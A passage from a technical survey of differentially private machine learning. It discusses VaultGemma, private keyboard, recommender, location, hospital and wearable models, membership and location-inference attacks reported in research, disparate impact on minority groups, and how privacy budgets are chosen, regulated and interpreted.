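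Google used these methods to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They trained the model for 100,000 updates of about 518,000 sequences each. This is roughly 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of 20 for non-private models. The final error was within 1% of the scaling law's prediction.

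Even with this much computation, the loss of accuracy was large:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, non-private |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe. The largest relative loss is on factual questions. Many facts appear in only a few documents, so this fits the general pattern that noise harms rare information most.

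### How far the scaling laws apply to behaviour data

McKenna and colleagues expect their findings about the noise-batch ratio to hold outside language, because these findings follow from privacy accounting alone. The best model sizes transfer less well, since they depend on how quickly a model learns from text. The researchers trained every model from scratch and left fine-tuning for future work.

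A rough comparison still shows how different keyboards and recommenders are. McKenna and colleagues suggest data from about a billion people for a private model with a billion parameters at ε ≈ 10, or one parameter per person. The keyboard models are close to this ratio or below it, while the recommenders that Ding and colleagues tested are far above it:

| Model | People or devices | Parameters | Parameters per person |
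|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit LSTM | 763,430 | 1.35 million | 1.8 |
| SwiftKey, larger dataset | 6.8 million | About 6 million | 0.9 |
| Gboard, Brazil | 16.6 million | 2.4–4.4 million | 0.1–0.3 |
| MovieLens recommender, item table only | 6,040 | 219,000 | 36 |
| Amazon games recommender, item table only | 14,494 | 445,000 | 31 |

A recommender with more parameters per person can still learn something, but this ratio helps explain why SwiftKey lost less than 1% of its next-word accuracy at ε = 14, whereas the MovieLens recommender appeared to lose about half of its score at ε = 10. A shop with 14,000 customers would need far more customers or a much smaller model to reach the keyboard ratio, because buying more computers would not change its own ratio.

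### Fine-tuning with fewer examples

Pre-training can partly make up for a shortage of private data. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mellum, a code-completion model with four billion parameters, at the software company JetBrains. Mellum had already been trained on more than four trillion tokens of public code. The researchers froze its parameters and trained only small added matrices, a method called LoRA, so the noise affected far fewer parameters.

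They compared the original model with two versions fine-tuned on the company's internal code. The table shows three measures of how good the completions were:

| Model | Text overlap with the correct code | Score from a language-model judge | Longest-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Non-private, 8 million examples | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |
| Private, 80,000 examples | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |

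Private fine-tuning achieved 92% of the improvement in text overlap that non-private fine-tuning did, but only about 70% on the other two measures. Grigorenko and colleagues call the differences statistically insignificant. That is plausible for text overlap, but the differences on the other two measures are several times the reported uncertainty.

The private model also resisted a membership inference attack much better, with the attack's AUC falling from 0.901 to 0.606, where 0.5 is random guessing. However, the two models trained on very different amounts of data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy. The formal guarantee is also weak, because the paper reports ε ≈ 30 without giving δ, and the guarantee covers single examples rather than individual developers. JetBrains used the model only for research and did not deploy it.

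### Objections to public pre-training

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object in *Position* that "public" training data can itself be private. GPT-2, a language model trained on web pages, can complete a prompt with a real man's phone number because he once included it in documents that later appeared online. If a company fine-tunes GPT-2 with ε = 0.1, the new model may still reveal the number without violating the privacy guarantee. Likewise, SwiftKey's stated ε does not cover people whose Twitter posts were in the general text, and Gboard's ρ does not cover people who appear on the web pages Google used.

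One answer is to pre-train only on carefully selected sources or data whose owners have agreed to it. Tramèr and colleagues support this but point out that much of the benefit of pre-training seems to come from huge, unselected datasets. Another answer is to make pre-training private as well, as Google did with VaultGemma. This protects the web data, but only at the level of single sequences, and it considerably reduces accuracy.

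Their second objection is that tests on standard image datasets do not show that pre-training helps when the sensitive data are unlike anything on the web. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the best private model without pre-training reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8, while another private model, pre-trained on four billion web images, reached 86.8% at ε = 1. But those web images closely resemble ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a simpler set of photographs, a model trained on public data scored 96.2% without using any of the supposedly private training images.

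Later results with medical images are more encouraging. In a revised version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that privately fine-tuned models came close to the best non-private results on chest X-rays. But the X-ray study included no models trained privately from scratch, so it does not show how much pre-training helped.

The keyboard and code studies provide some evidence against this objection, because their models learned something from private data that they had not learned from public data. McMahan and colleagues report that training on public social media posts instead of real typing lowered accuracy on a keyboard test set by 2.5 percentage points. That drop is far larger than the 0.13 points lost to differential privacy in their Reddit experiment, although the two figures come from different datasets. At JetBrains, even the model trained with differential privacy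 clearly outperformed the one trained only on public code.

Tramèr and colleagues also warn that the best pre-trained models are too large to run on personal devices, so people must send their data to a server to use them. The concern would apply to a recommender built on a large language model, but not to SwiftKey's 6 MB model.

### Item catalogues have no public equivalent

Public text helps a keyboard model because words mean much the same thing in different kinds of text. A model that has learned "tent" from web pages can reuse that word's vector when it starts training on typing data. A shop's product number means nothing outside the shop, so its row in the embedding table normally starts from random values, and the model can then learn about the product only from gradients with noise added.

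A developer could use a public language model to turn each product's description into a starting vector. This would place similar tents near one another before private training begins, which should help rare products most. But descriptions reveal little about what people buy next or how often they reorder, so the model would still have to learn those patterns from private data.

Purchase logs from another shop would contain such patterns, but the first objection applies to them too, because they record the behaviour of real people who may not have agreed to this use. Tramèr and colleagues recommend testing private learning on user reviews and on the film ratings that Netflix released for a public competition, which they consider more realistic tests than web photographs. Tests on such data would show whether pre-training still helps when little public data resembles the target.

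## Location, health and sensor data from small groups of people

Keyboard models rely little on any one person's data because millions of people type the same phrases. Location and health data vary more from person to person. Knowing where Ana lives and works helps predict her next stop but hardly anyone else's. The datasets are also small, often covering a few thousand people or fewer. Reported losses from DP-SGD on such data range from about 1% to nearly all of a model's accuracy. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the models predict, how well the researchers tuned them and what their privacy guarantees cover.

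### Attacks on place recommenders

A place recommender predicts where someone will go next from their check-ins, each of which records a user's place and time. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Where Have You Been?*, attacked three such models trained on New York check-ins from Foursquare and Gowalla. The Foursquare data has 1,070 users, 4,556 places and 63,648 check-ins, and the Gowalla data has 1,419 users, 2,559 places and 32,633 check-ins. The researchers removed users and places with fewer than ten check-ins and split each user's history into one-day trajectories.

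Without privacy, the models reached these top-10 accuracies (the same measure as HIT@10):

| Model | Foursquare | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|
| GETNext, a transformer | 71% | 48% |
| LSTPM, a hierarchical LSTM | 67% | 39% |
| A basic recurrent network | 68% | 26% |

The models take the user's identity as an input, so they can learn that two people who leave the same café usually go to different places. This makes the models more accurate, but it also lets an attacker query them about a particular person. Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker can do this and see the scores for every place. A business partner or an employee might have such access, but an ordinary app user would not.

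| What the attacker wants to learn | Extra knowledge needed | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A user's most visited place | None | No clear pattern |
| A user's route | Where the route starts | People who went to few different places |
| Whether a user went to a given place | Similar data for training comparison models | Places with few visitors or little activity nearby |
| Whether a given route was in the training data | Similar data for training comparison models | People with few check-ins, and routes that cross few others |

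The attack to identify a user's most visited place succeeded for about 30% of users against GETNext on the Foursquare data, compared with 0.02% for a random guess. The attack works because the models overlearn favourite places. In a test with ten users and random starting points, 32.5% of queries returned the user's most visited place, although it made up 18.7% of their data.

This leak is hard to separate from the model's purpose, because someone's most visited place is often a good prediction of where they will go next. A model that doesn't leak that place at all must predict less well for that person. More accurate models generally leaked more, although membership inference sometimes worked better against the basic recurrent network than against the two newer models.

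### The fall from 71% to 4.97%

When Cai and colleagues trained with DP-SGD at a stated ε = 5 and δ = 0.001, top-10 accuracy on the Foursquare data fell from 71% to 4.97%. Ten places picked at random would include the right one 0.22% of the time, so the private model had learned something, though perhaps only which places are popular.

The stated ε comes from the formula for a single noisy release, which gives a noise multiplier of √(2 ln(1.25/0.001))/5, or about 0.76. As explained earlier, that formula does not cover a whole training run. The paper does not name a privacy accountant.

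The paper's appendix gives default training settings of 200 epochs and batches of 32. If the DP-SGD run used them, with about 14,160 training trajectories, it made about 88,500 updates at a sampling rate of 0.23%. The approximate formula from the section on accounting then gives ε ≈ 5.1 at δ = 0.001. The stated value is therefore about right, but only by coincidence, and it applies only to a single one-day trajectory when batches are sampled randomly. The average user has about 13 training trajectories, and for all of them together the same calculation gives an ε in the hundreds, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. A δ of 0.001 is also loose for 14,160 trajectories.

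The model thus lost almost all of its accuracy without providing user-level privacy. Poor settings probably explain part of the loss. If the model stores 50 numbers per place, the place table alone has about 228,000 parameters. With batches of 32, the noise in each update would then be about 11 times as long as the longest possible signal. With batches of 4,096 and the same number of epochs, ε = 5 would require a noise multiplier of about 5.3, but the noise would be only 0.6 times as long as the longest signal. The run would have about 690 updates, so the learning rate would need retuning too. Cai and colleagues report no tuning of the batch size or learning rate for DP-SGD.

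The paper's own explanation is that the model has to choose among more than 4,000 places and learn each user's habits from little data. This is also plausible, and better tuning would not remove the problem. The test trajectories come from the same people as the training data, so some of the 71% accuracy depends on remembering individuals. A strict user-level guarantee prevents this, however well the model is tuned. The 4.97% figure shows how badly an apparently untuned DP-SGD run can do, but it does not establish how much accuracy must be lost to privacy.

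### Protecting only selected places

Cai and colleagues argue that DP-SGD wastes protection on check-ins that nobody considers sensitive. They tested a selective method called JFT ("just fine-tune twice"), which another research group had developed for language models:

1. Remove the sensitive information, such as home addresses, from the training data and train normally on the rest.
2. Fine-tune the model on the original data with DP-SGD.

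The model learns most general patterns in the first phase, without noise. In the tests, the developer protected either nearly all the information an attack could reveal or a random part of it, such as 30%.

| Attack | Protecting nearly everything | Protecting a chosen part |
|---|---|---|
| Most visited place | Success fell from 30% to 1%, for a 10% loss of utility | Much less leakage from the chosen places, for a negligible loss |
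| Route | Effective | Effective |
| Visit to a given place | Fairly effective, but with a large loss | A 20% loss even when covering only 30% of user–place pairs |
| Route in the training data | Large loss | Effective for a small loss |

Visits to particular places were the hardest to protect, because the developer has to remove so many user–place pairs that the model learns from broken sequences in the first phase. No defence stopped all four attacks with only a small loss of utility.

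Cai and colleagues also tried replacing each sensitive place with a random nearby one, using noise designed to hide the true place among others within 400 metres. This protected users against the attack on favourite places about as well as JFT did. It was slightly less accurate at predicting the exact place, but often recommended somewhere close to it.

The main weakness of selective protection is that someone has to decide in advance what is sensitive. If Ana's home is masked but her daily visits to the café next door are not, the model can still learn roughly where she lives during the first phase. The guarantee does not cover this inference, because it applies only to the masked information.

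### Pooling several people's trajectories

A study of Tokyo check-ins reported a much smaller loss under user-level privacy. *Differentially-Private Next-Location Prediction with Neural Networks* introduced the method, and Ahuja (2022) describes it in detail in *Differentially Private Learned Models for Location Services*. The data contain 739,828 check-ins at 5,069 places by 4,602 people, or about 161 check-ins per person.

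The model is a skip-gram, a simple network first used to learn word meanings. It learns a vector for each place so that places people visit close together in time have similar vectors. It recommends places by averaging the vectors of someone's recent check-ins and finding the places whose vectors are most similar to that average. It stores nothing about individual users and ignores the order of the recent check-ins.

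During training, the model compares each true pair of neighbouring places with 16 randomly drawn places instead of all 5,069. Each update therefore changes only a few rows of the output table, which keeps gradients small, so clipping removes less of them. Ahuja draws the random places uniformly, because drawing popular places more often would require private information about which places are popular.

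The main change to DP-SGD is that several people share one clipped update:

1. Sample each user with a fixed probability, such as 6%.
2. Put the sampled users into random groups of, for example, four.
3. Train a copy of the model on each group's check-ins and record how its parameters change.
4. Clip each group's change to length C, sum the changes and add noise.

Pooling gives each update more varied data, but it also leaves fewer updates to outweigh the noise. Accuracy levelled off at about five people per group and fell in larger groups.

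The non-private model had a HIT@10 of 29.5%, and the best private model reached about 24%, or 81% of the non-private score. The experiments used privacy budgets of up to ε = 4 with δ = 0.0002. Pooling also outperformed ordinary user-level DP-SGD and trained up to 4.8 times faster.

Ahuja's privacy proof appears to contain a mistake. Ahuja argues that one person can change the sum by at most C because each person belongs to only one group. That would be true if adding Ana always created a new group. But Ana can join an existing group, and her data can then change its clipped update from (C, 0) to (−C, 0), a difference of 2C. The method therefore needs twice as much noise to meet the stated guarantee. By the approximate formula, with a noise multiplier of 2.5, a stated ε of 4 would really be about 11.

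The mistake also makes the comparison with ordinary DP-SGD unfair. Ordinary DP-SGD has one person per group, so the limit of C is correct there, and only the pooled method ran with too little noise. Pooling may still help at equal privacy, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

The results from Tokyo and New York differ for other reasons too. Ahuja tested the model on 100 people who were not in the training data, so memorising individuals could not improve the score. This helps explain why the non-private score was only 29.5%, and why privacy removed less of it. The private Tokyo model also had about four times as many users to learn from, each with nearly three times as many check-ins.

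*In Search of Lost Utility* (2020) simplifies the task further. Its network predicts the next stop from the current place, the time and the final destination, and ignores how the person reached the current place. The paper justifies this by citing studies in which the last one or two places were enough for accurate predictions. *Private Next Location Prediction using Transformers* (2025) returns to a more flexible type of network.

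### Forecasting crowds

Privacy reduces a model's utility much less when the model predicts crowds instead of individuals. In *Differentially Private Multivariate Time Series Forecasting of Aggregated Human Mobility*, Arcolezi, Couchot and colleagues (2022) forecast how many people would be in each of six regions of Paris in the next half hour. The counts came from the phone company Orange and averaged between about 4,000 and 117,000 people per region. The researchers trained on 65 days of data and tested on the following seven.

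Their best model was a GRU that reads the last three hours of counts both forwards and backwards. They compared DP-SGD with adding noise directly to the counts. The table gives the root-mean-square error, averaged over the regions:

| Method | Error | Increase over the non-private GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing changes | 1,503.6 | 23.8% |
| GRU without privacy | 1,214.3 | – |
| GRU with DP-SGD | 1,221.2 to 1,231.3 | 0.57% to 1.40% |
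| GRU trained on noisy counts | 1,221.8 to 1,248.4 | 0.62% to 2.81% |

If one person changes one count by one, the stated guarantees require noise with a standard deviation of roughly 90 to 180 people. This is small compared with forecasting errors of more than 1,000, which explains the results for noisy counts.

The DP-SGD results are harder to believe. The run with the strictest guarantee trained a network of at least 1.35 million parameters with a noise multiplier of 500, batches of five and about 62,400 updates. By the calculation in the section on noise, the total noise would be more than 450 times as large as the largest possible total signal. For the most accurate DP-SGD model, the ratio would still be about 58. A network trained with that much noise should hardly be able to forecast anything, so the software may have added less noise than intended. The evidence that private crowd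 forecasting loses little accuracy therefore comes mainly from the noisy counts.

The stated ε of 0.03 to 0.07 also covers only one half-hour sample. Someone who was in the region throughout contributes to all 3,120 training samples. Arcolezi and colleagues add up the privacy losses for such a person and get a total ε of 99 to 203. They compare one of these totals, 111, with the ε values of systems already in use, because it amounts to about 1.7 per day. But a resident who appears in the data every day needs protection for the whole period.

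### Hospital records

Health datasets often have small populations and rare outcomes. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) used records of 21,877 intensive-care stays, each with 69 hourly measurements over 24 hours. They predicted whether the patient would die in intensive care, whether the stay would last more than three days, and when the patient would need drugs to raise blood pressure.

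The table gives the AUC at three levels of privacy. GRU-D is a GRU designed for records with missing measurements, and logistic regression is a simple linear model.

| Task | Model | No privacy | ε above 100,000 | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 (ε = 3.54) |
| Death | GRU-D | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 (ε = 2.65) |
| Long stay | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 (ε = 3.54) |
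| Long stay | GRU-D | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 (ε = 2.65) |
| Blood-pressure drugs | Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 (ε = 0.94) |
| Blood-pressure drugs | Convolutional network | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 (ε = 0.66) |

At ε = 2.65, the GRU-D model predicted deaths barely better than guessing. Its performance fell much less for long stays, which are common. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that privacy reduces performance most when the outcome is rare, because the model has few examples of it and DP-SGD limits what it can learn from each.

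In the fourth column, ε is above 100,000, which gives effectively no privacy protection, yet the AUC of GRU-D for predicting deaths has already fallen from 0.79 to 0.59. Most of the loss occurred with very little noise, so clipping or settings that did not suit private training may also be responsible.

In the same study, a chest X-ray model trained with DP-SGD did about as well as guessing, with an AUC of 0.49 at ε = 0.84 and only 0.51 even at ε above 100,000. The later private X-ray models mentioned in the previous section came close to the best non-private ones, so privacy did not make the early failure unavoidable. Better results may also be possible on the hospital time series, although they have no equivalent of the public images that helped the later X-ray models.

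Suriyakumar and colleagues also conclude that linear models lose less performance than neural networks when trained privately. Their figures support this for predicting deaths and the use of blood-pressure drugs, though the linear models had a larger ε in both cases. For predicting long stays, GRU-D lost less than logistic regression, at a smaller ε.

### Stress detection from smartwatches

WESAD, a standard dataset for detecting stress from wearable sensors, contains recordings of only 15 people. *Generating Synthetic Health Sensor Data for Privacy-Preserving Wearable Stress Detection* (2024) identifies only one earlier wrist-sensor study on WESAD that used differential privacy. That study's results suggested a substantial loss of accuracy. The 2024 paper reports better results from training with synthetic data, especially at ε = 0.1.

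With so few people, the definition of differential privacy limits how much any algorithm can learn under a user-level guarantee. By the group-privacy rule, at ε = 0.1 per person, removing all 15 people changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, apart from a small addition for δ. If training on no data would produce a good stress detector 1% of the time, training on all 15 people could produce one at most about 4.5% of the time. Training an accurate model at ε = 0.1 therefore requires either protecting something smaller than a person, such as a short window of readings, or learning mostly from other data.

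The limit soon becomes irrelevant as ε or the number of people grows. At ε = 1, the factor for 15 people is about 3.3 million. The noise DP-SGD adds is then a more serious obstacle than the definition, because 15 clipped gradients can do little to outweigh it.

### Why uncommon people lose more

Even in a large dataset, some people have few others like them. Clipping tends to affect these people most. A model that has learned the common pattern predicts their data poorly, so their gradients are large and clipping shrinks them more.

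In a hypothetical city with 90 office workers and 10 night-shift nurses, a single parameter affects predictions for both groups. Each office worker's gradient is +0.5, and each nurse's is −5. Without clipping, the gradients sum to 45 − 50 = −5, so the update improves predictions for the nurses. Clipping at C = 1 reduces each nurse's gradient to −1, so the sum becomes 45 − 10 = +35 and the update favours the office workers. Because there are only 10 nurses, their combined signal is also weaker relative to the noise, as it is for rare items.

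Raising the clipping norm C would help the nurses but add more noise for everyone. Even a perfect algorithm would face a more basic obstacle. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2020) shows that when data consist of many small subgroups, some with only one member in the training set, the most accurate model has to memorise some individual records. It is impossible to know from the training data whether such a record is an oddity or the only example of a pattern that future people will share. Memorising it does little harm in the first case and improves predictions in the second.

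Differential privacy limits this memorisation. Suppose that training without one patient gives a 10% chance of a model that predicts correctly for people like her. At ε = 1, including her can multiply that chance by at most e, raising it to about 27%. If five patients share her pattern, the factor for including all five is e^5, or about 148, so the group-privacy rule no longer gives a useful limit. People with even a few others like them can therefore benefit much more from private training.

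In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) report experiments in which DP-SGD reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. A private model that classified faces by gender was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was larger than in the non-private model. They found similar effects in other image tasks and in classifying the sentiment of text.

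In the hospital study, Suriyakumar and colleagues compared white and Black patients on four standard fairness measures and found that DP-SGD barely changed the gaps between them. They suspect this is because the models had become so inaccurate for everyone that a difference could not show. A gap can even shrink while both groups become worse off, for example if accuracy falls from 80% to 60% in one group and from 65% to 55% in the other.

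They then estimated how much each group's training records helped or harmed predictions for test patients. Adding strict privacy changed the most helpful records for predicting deaths from those of patients who died to those of survivors. For Black test patients, the most helpful records changed from those of Black patients to those of white patients. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because the average influence of Black patients' records on Black test patients fell from 0.44 to 0.12, with standard deviations of 2.19 and 1.45. The method also works only for the logistic regression model.

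Comparisons between large groups can also miss losses like those that users with unusual tastes had in Parsarad and Wagner's tests, because people with uncommon habits may not belong to any group that researchers compare.

Suriyakumar and colleagues reject giving weaker privacy to people with uncommon patterns in health care, because patients from minority groups would have to choose between worse predictions and a greater risk of exposure. They suggest tracking each person's actual privacy loss instead, since people with common patterns often use less of the privacy budget than the worst-case calculation assumes. This could allow clipping to vary between people. The location attacks are another reason not to weaken protection, since some of the easiest visits to detect were to places that few other people went.

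## How privacy budgets are chosen and tested

Developers mostly choose ε and δ themselves. Many follow convention or take the smallest ε at which the product still works, while some researchers start from the attack risk a company will accept. Cynthia Dwork, a co-inventor of differential privacy, considers the decision to use it a policy decision, not a technical one. Yet according to Harvard's engineering school, general audiences always ask her first how to choose ε.

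### Choosing δ

Practitioners usually set δ well below one over the number of privacy units. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) gives a typical range of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. If each of a shop's 100,000 customers is a privacy unit, δ should be well below 10⁻⁵, and 10⁻⁶ is a reasonable choice.

A stricter (smaller) δ raises ε only slightly. In the earlier example of a shop that trains for 1,000 steps with σ = 1, ε is about 1.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 1.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Both pairs describe the same training run, so values of ε are comparable only at the same δ.

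With Gaussian noise, most privacy losses that exceed ε do so only slightly, so δ is not the probability that Ana's whole history leaks.

### Choosing ε by convention or by accuracy

Ponomareva and colleagues divide values of ε into three tiers. Values up to 1 give strong formal protection, values above 1 and up to 10 give reasonable protection, and larger values give little or none by themselves. They advise developers to aim for the lowest tier they can reach.

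Experts disagree about how large ε can acceptably be. In interviews for *We Need a Standard* (2025), they reported values from 0.001 to 20. Five experts considered values up to 4 common or ideal, and two found values up to 10 reasonable for flexible applications. One described ε above 10 as "basically no privacy", while another accepted up to 20 for high-dimensional data. Accuracy is harder to achieve with high-dimensional data, but this doesn't show that people face less risk at ε = 20.

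Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Differential Privacy in Data Analysis*, observe that companies usually have a fixed accuracy requirement for a product and adjust the privacy guarantee to meet it. They propose predicting accuracy at other values of ε from one trained model, by calculating how its parameters would change with ε. Their method needs a convex training objective and adds noise to that objective instead of to the gradients, so it does not apply to neural networks trained with DP-SGD. The developer of a next-item model therefore has to train it at several values of ε.

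Choosing ε to preserve accuracy can lead to a very weak privacy guarantee. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) uses ε ≈ 13.4 because models with ε below 1 did about as well as guessing. At 13.4, one unit's data can multiply the probability of an outcome by about 660,000. The paper defends this value partly by arguing that it aims only to stop a server from reconstructing exact inputs. That aim is legitimate, but a direct test of reconstruction would be better evidence of meeting it than a value of ε. The paper also cites Apple's keyboard, at ε ≈ 8, as a precedent.

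### Official guidance

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais et al., 2025). The guidelines are meant to help organisations assess claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody can re-identify a person in a database.

In the draft of NIST SP 800-226, Near and Darais (2023) described ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. They noted that many deployments use values up to 20, which do not always give meaningful privacy, and that researchers have not settled how to set ε. The final version warns that values above 10 may not protect people, especially outliers, according to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance. The summary also lists user-level privacy as the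 safest default and encourages developers to publish their parameters.

The draft puts ε and the privacy unit at the top of a pyramid that also includes correct software, security and access control. If someone steals the raw purchase log, even a small ε does not protect the people in it.

In the European Union, the legal question is whether a trained model counts as anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July 2026. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data count as anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about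 the person from it. Data that fail any of these three criteria need further analysis.

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) explains that inference matters most for trained models. The draft guidelines describe a test that compares the result produced with a person's records to the result produced without them. Differential privacy limits the difference between these two results, but the guidelines do not mention it, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set values for its parameters.

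The draft's wording favours user-level privacy because the EDPB defines a record as all the values known to relate to the same individual. Removing Ana's record would therefore remove her whole purchase history, so a guarantee for each purchase would not address the comparison between the data with and without her record.

### Public registries

Since official guidance leaves ε open, many developers look at what others have done. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines keeps *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. These entries involve records of behaviour:

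| Deployment | ε | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping, page-view counts | 1 | One user's activity in one day |
| Wikipedia page views, since February 2023 | 0.72 | One user's activity in one day |
| Google urban mobility data | 0.66 | Whether a user made a particular trip in one week |
| Apple QuickType, new words | 16 | One user's activity in one day |
| LinkedIn audience statistics | 34.9 | One user's data in one month, against one analyst |
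| Microsoft's policy for machine learning | 4 | One user's data over six months |

The values of ε in this table are not comparable because the privacy units differ. Google Shopping's ε of 1 covers a single day, for example, so simple addition gives a daily user a total of 365 for the year. Apple's figure is for local differential privacy, not DP-SGD, so the cardiovascular paper's comparison with Apple provides little support for its own ε. Most entries in the table are statistics, which need far fewer noisy releases than training a neural network does.

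Public lists can expose mistakes. The energy company OhmConnect shared electricity data with a stated ε of 0.843. The technical paper had calculated this by multiplying the original ε of 6.8 by the sampling rate of 0.124. Desfontaines used the correct formula for privacy amplification and calculated an ε of 4.72. The paper on Google's mobility data originally did not state its privacy unit, so readers could have assumed that it protected everything about a user. Google's researchers published a clarification after others pointed this out.

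OpenDP, an open-source project led by a team at Harvard, hosts a more formal registry that grew out of a 2019 proposal by Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) reports that it held over 30 entries by December 2025. OpenDP hopes that best practices will emerge from comparing deployments. The registry's tiers show how much detail an entry discloses, not how good the deployment is (OpenDP, *Deployments Registry*). NIST has proposed to host the registry, and the proposal was still under revision in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

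*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) finds no consensus on how to document a deployment. Altman and colleagues observe that engineers are already starting to use the few published values of ε as benchmarks. This is risky because a company that copies another's ε may also copy a compromise made for a different product and privacy unit.

### What ε means for an attacker

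The attack risk behind a value of ε is easier to judge than the value itself. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Ana is in the training data. Before seeing the model, the attacker has some prior odds that she is. By Bayes' rule, the model multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probability with her data to its probability without them. Pure differential privacy, in which δ = 0, limits this ratio to e^ε. With even prior odds, the attacker's confidence can therefore be at most

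e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The table also shows the limit for an attacker who starts with a 1% probability that Ana is in the data:

| ε | Limit from a 50% prior | Limit from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |
| 14 | 99.9999% | 99.99% |

At ε = 14, the value SwiftKey targeted, neither limit is useful. With DP-SGD, δ is above zero, so rare outcomes can exceed all of these limits.

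An attacker may already know that Ana is a shop's customer and want to decide which of two purchase histories is hers. The privacy guarantee limits this inference less tightly than it limits guesses about whether she is in the data. If the guarantee is defined for adding or removing one person, replacing one history with the other can change the odds by a factor of up to e^(2ε). At ε = 1 and even prior odds, the attacker's confidence can reach 88% rather than 73%.

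A company can also derive ε from the risk it is willing to accept. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, ask the developer to set a limit on an attacker's final odds of learning something sensitive, and then convert that limit into ε. In the membership example, suppose the shop accepts that an attacker's confidence may rise from 1% to 10%. The odds rise from 1/99 to 1/9, a factor of 11, so ε may be at most ln 11, or about 2.4. This maximum depends on the assumed prior. With the same ε, an attacker who starts at 50% could reach 92%.

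*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023) calculates a relative disclosure risk for each person in the dataset, and the data controller uses these risks to choose ε. An ε chosen this way depends on private data and could reveal information about that data, so the paper also presents a version that selects and publishes ε with differential privacy.

### Why the attack limit is a worst case

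These limits apply to the most revealing output the training procedure could produce. They also assume an attacker who knows everyone else's data and sees every intermediate model. With Gaussian noise, most outputs reveal much less, even to that attacker.

The approximation from the section on accounting treats a whole training run as one noisy release. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that release has μ = 1.53. With even prior odds, the best possible attacker would guess Ana's membership correctly about 78% of the time. The limit of 99.97% applies only to the rare outputs that most clearly reveal her membership.

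This gap means that a developer who cares about a particular attack can add less noise by calibrating to that attack directly. Suppose the shop decides that an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of outsiders should correctly flag at most 10% of the people in the data. There are two ways to set the noise for a single release:

- Through ε: the ratio of 10% to 1% is 10, so the shop sets ε = ln 10, or 2.3. At δ = 10⁻⁶, this needs a noise multiplier of 1.96.
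- Directly: the best attack on Gaussian noise with multiplier σ correctly flags a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.01) + 1/σ) of members, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Setting this share to 10% gives σ = 0.96.

Calibrating noise directly to attack risk meets the same target with half the noise needed when calibrating through ε. Calibrating through ε adds more noise than necessary because a single pair (ε, δ) describes only one point on the curve of possible attacks. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* cites recent work in which calibration to attack risk significantly increased utility.

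Adding less noise raises ε from 2.3 to about 5.1 and weakens protection against more cautious attackers. An attacker who wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 outsiders could then correctly flag 64 in 100,000 members, compared with about 10 under the noisier release. The shop should therefore base the noise level on the attack that would do the most harm, and still publish ε and δ.

### The dispute over large budgets

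Many differentially private models have an ε so large that the formal guarantee means little. Since *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) compared formal guarantees with measured leakage, researchers have disputed whether such models protect people anyway.

One study trained some models on 10,000 photographs and others on 10,000 shopping records. The shopping records cover 100 popular products but don't include the order of purchases, and the model sorts customers into 100 purchasing styles. Without privacy, a small neural network classified 60.5% of the test customers correctly. With the tightest privacy accounting tested, the private network came close to this only at ε = 1,000.

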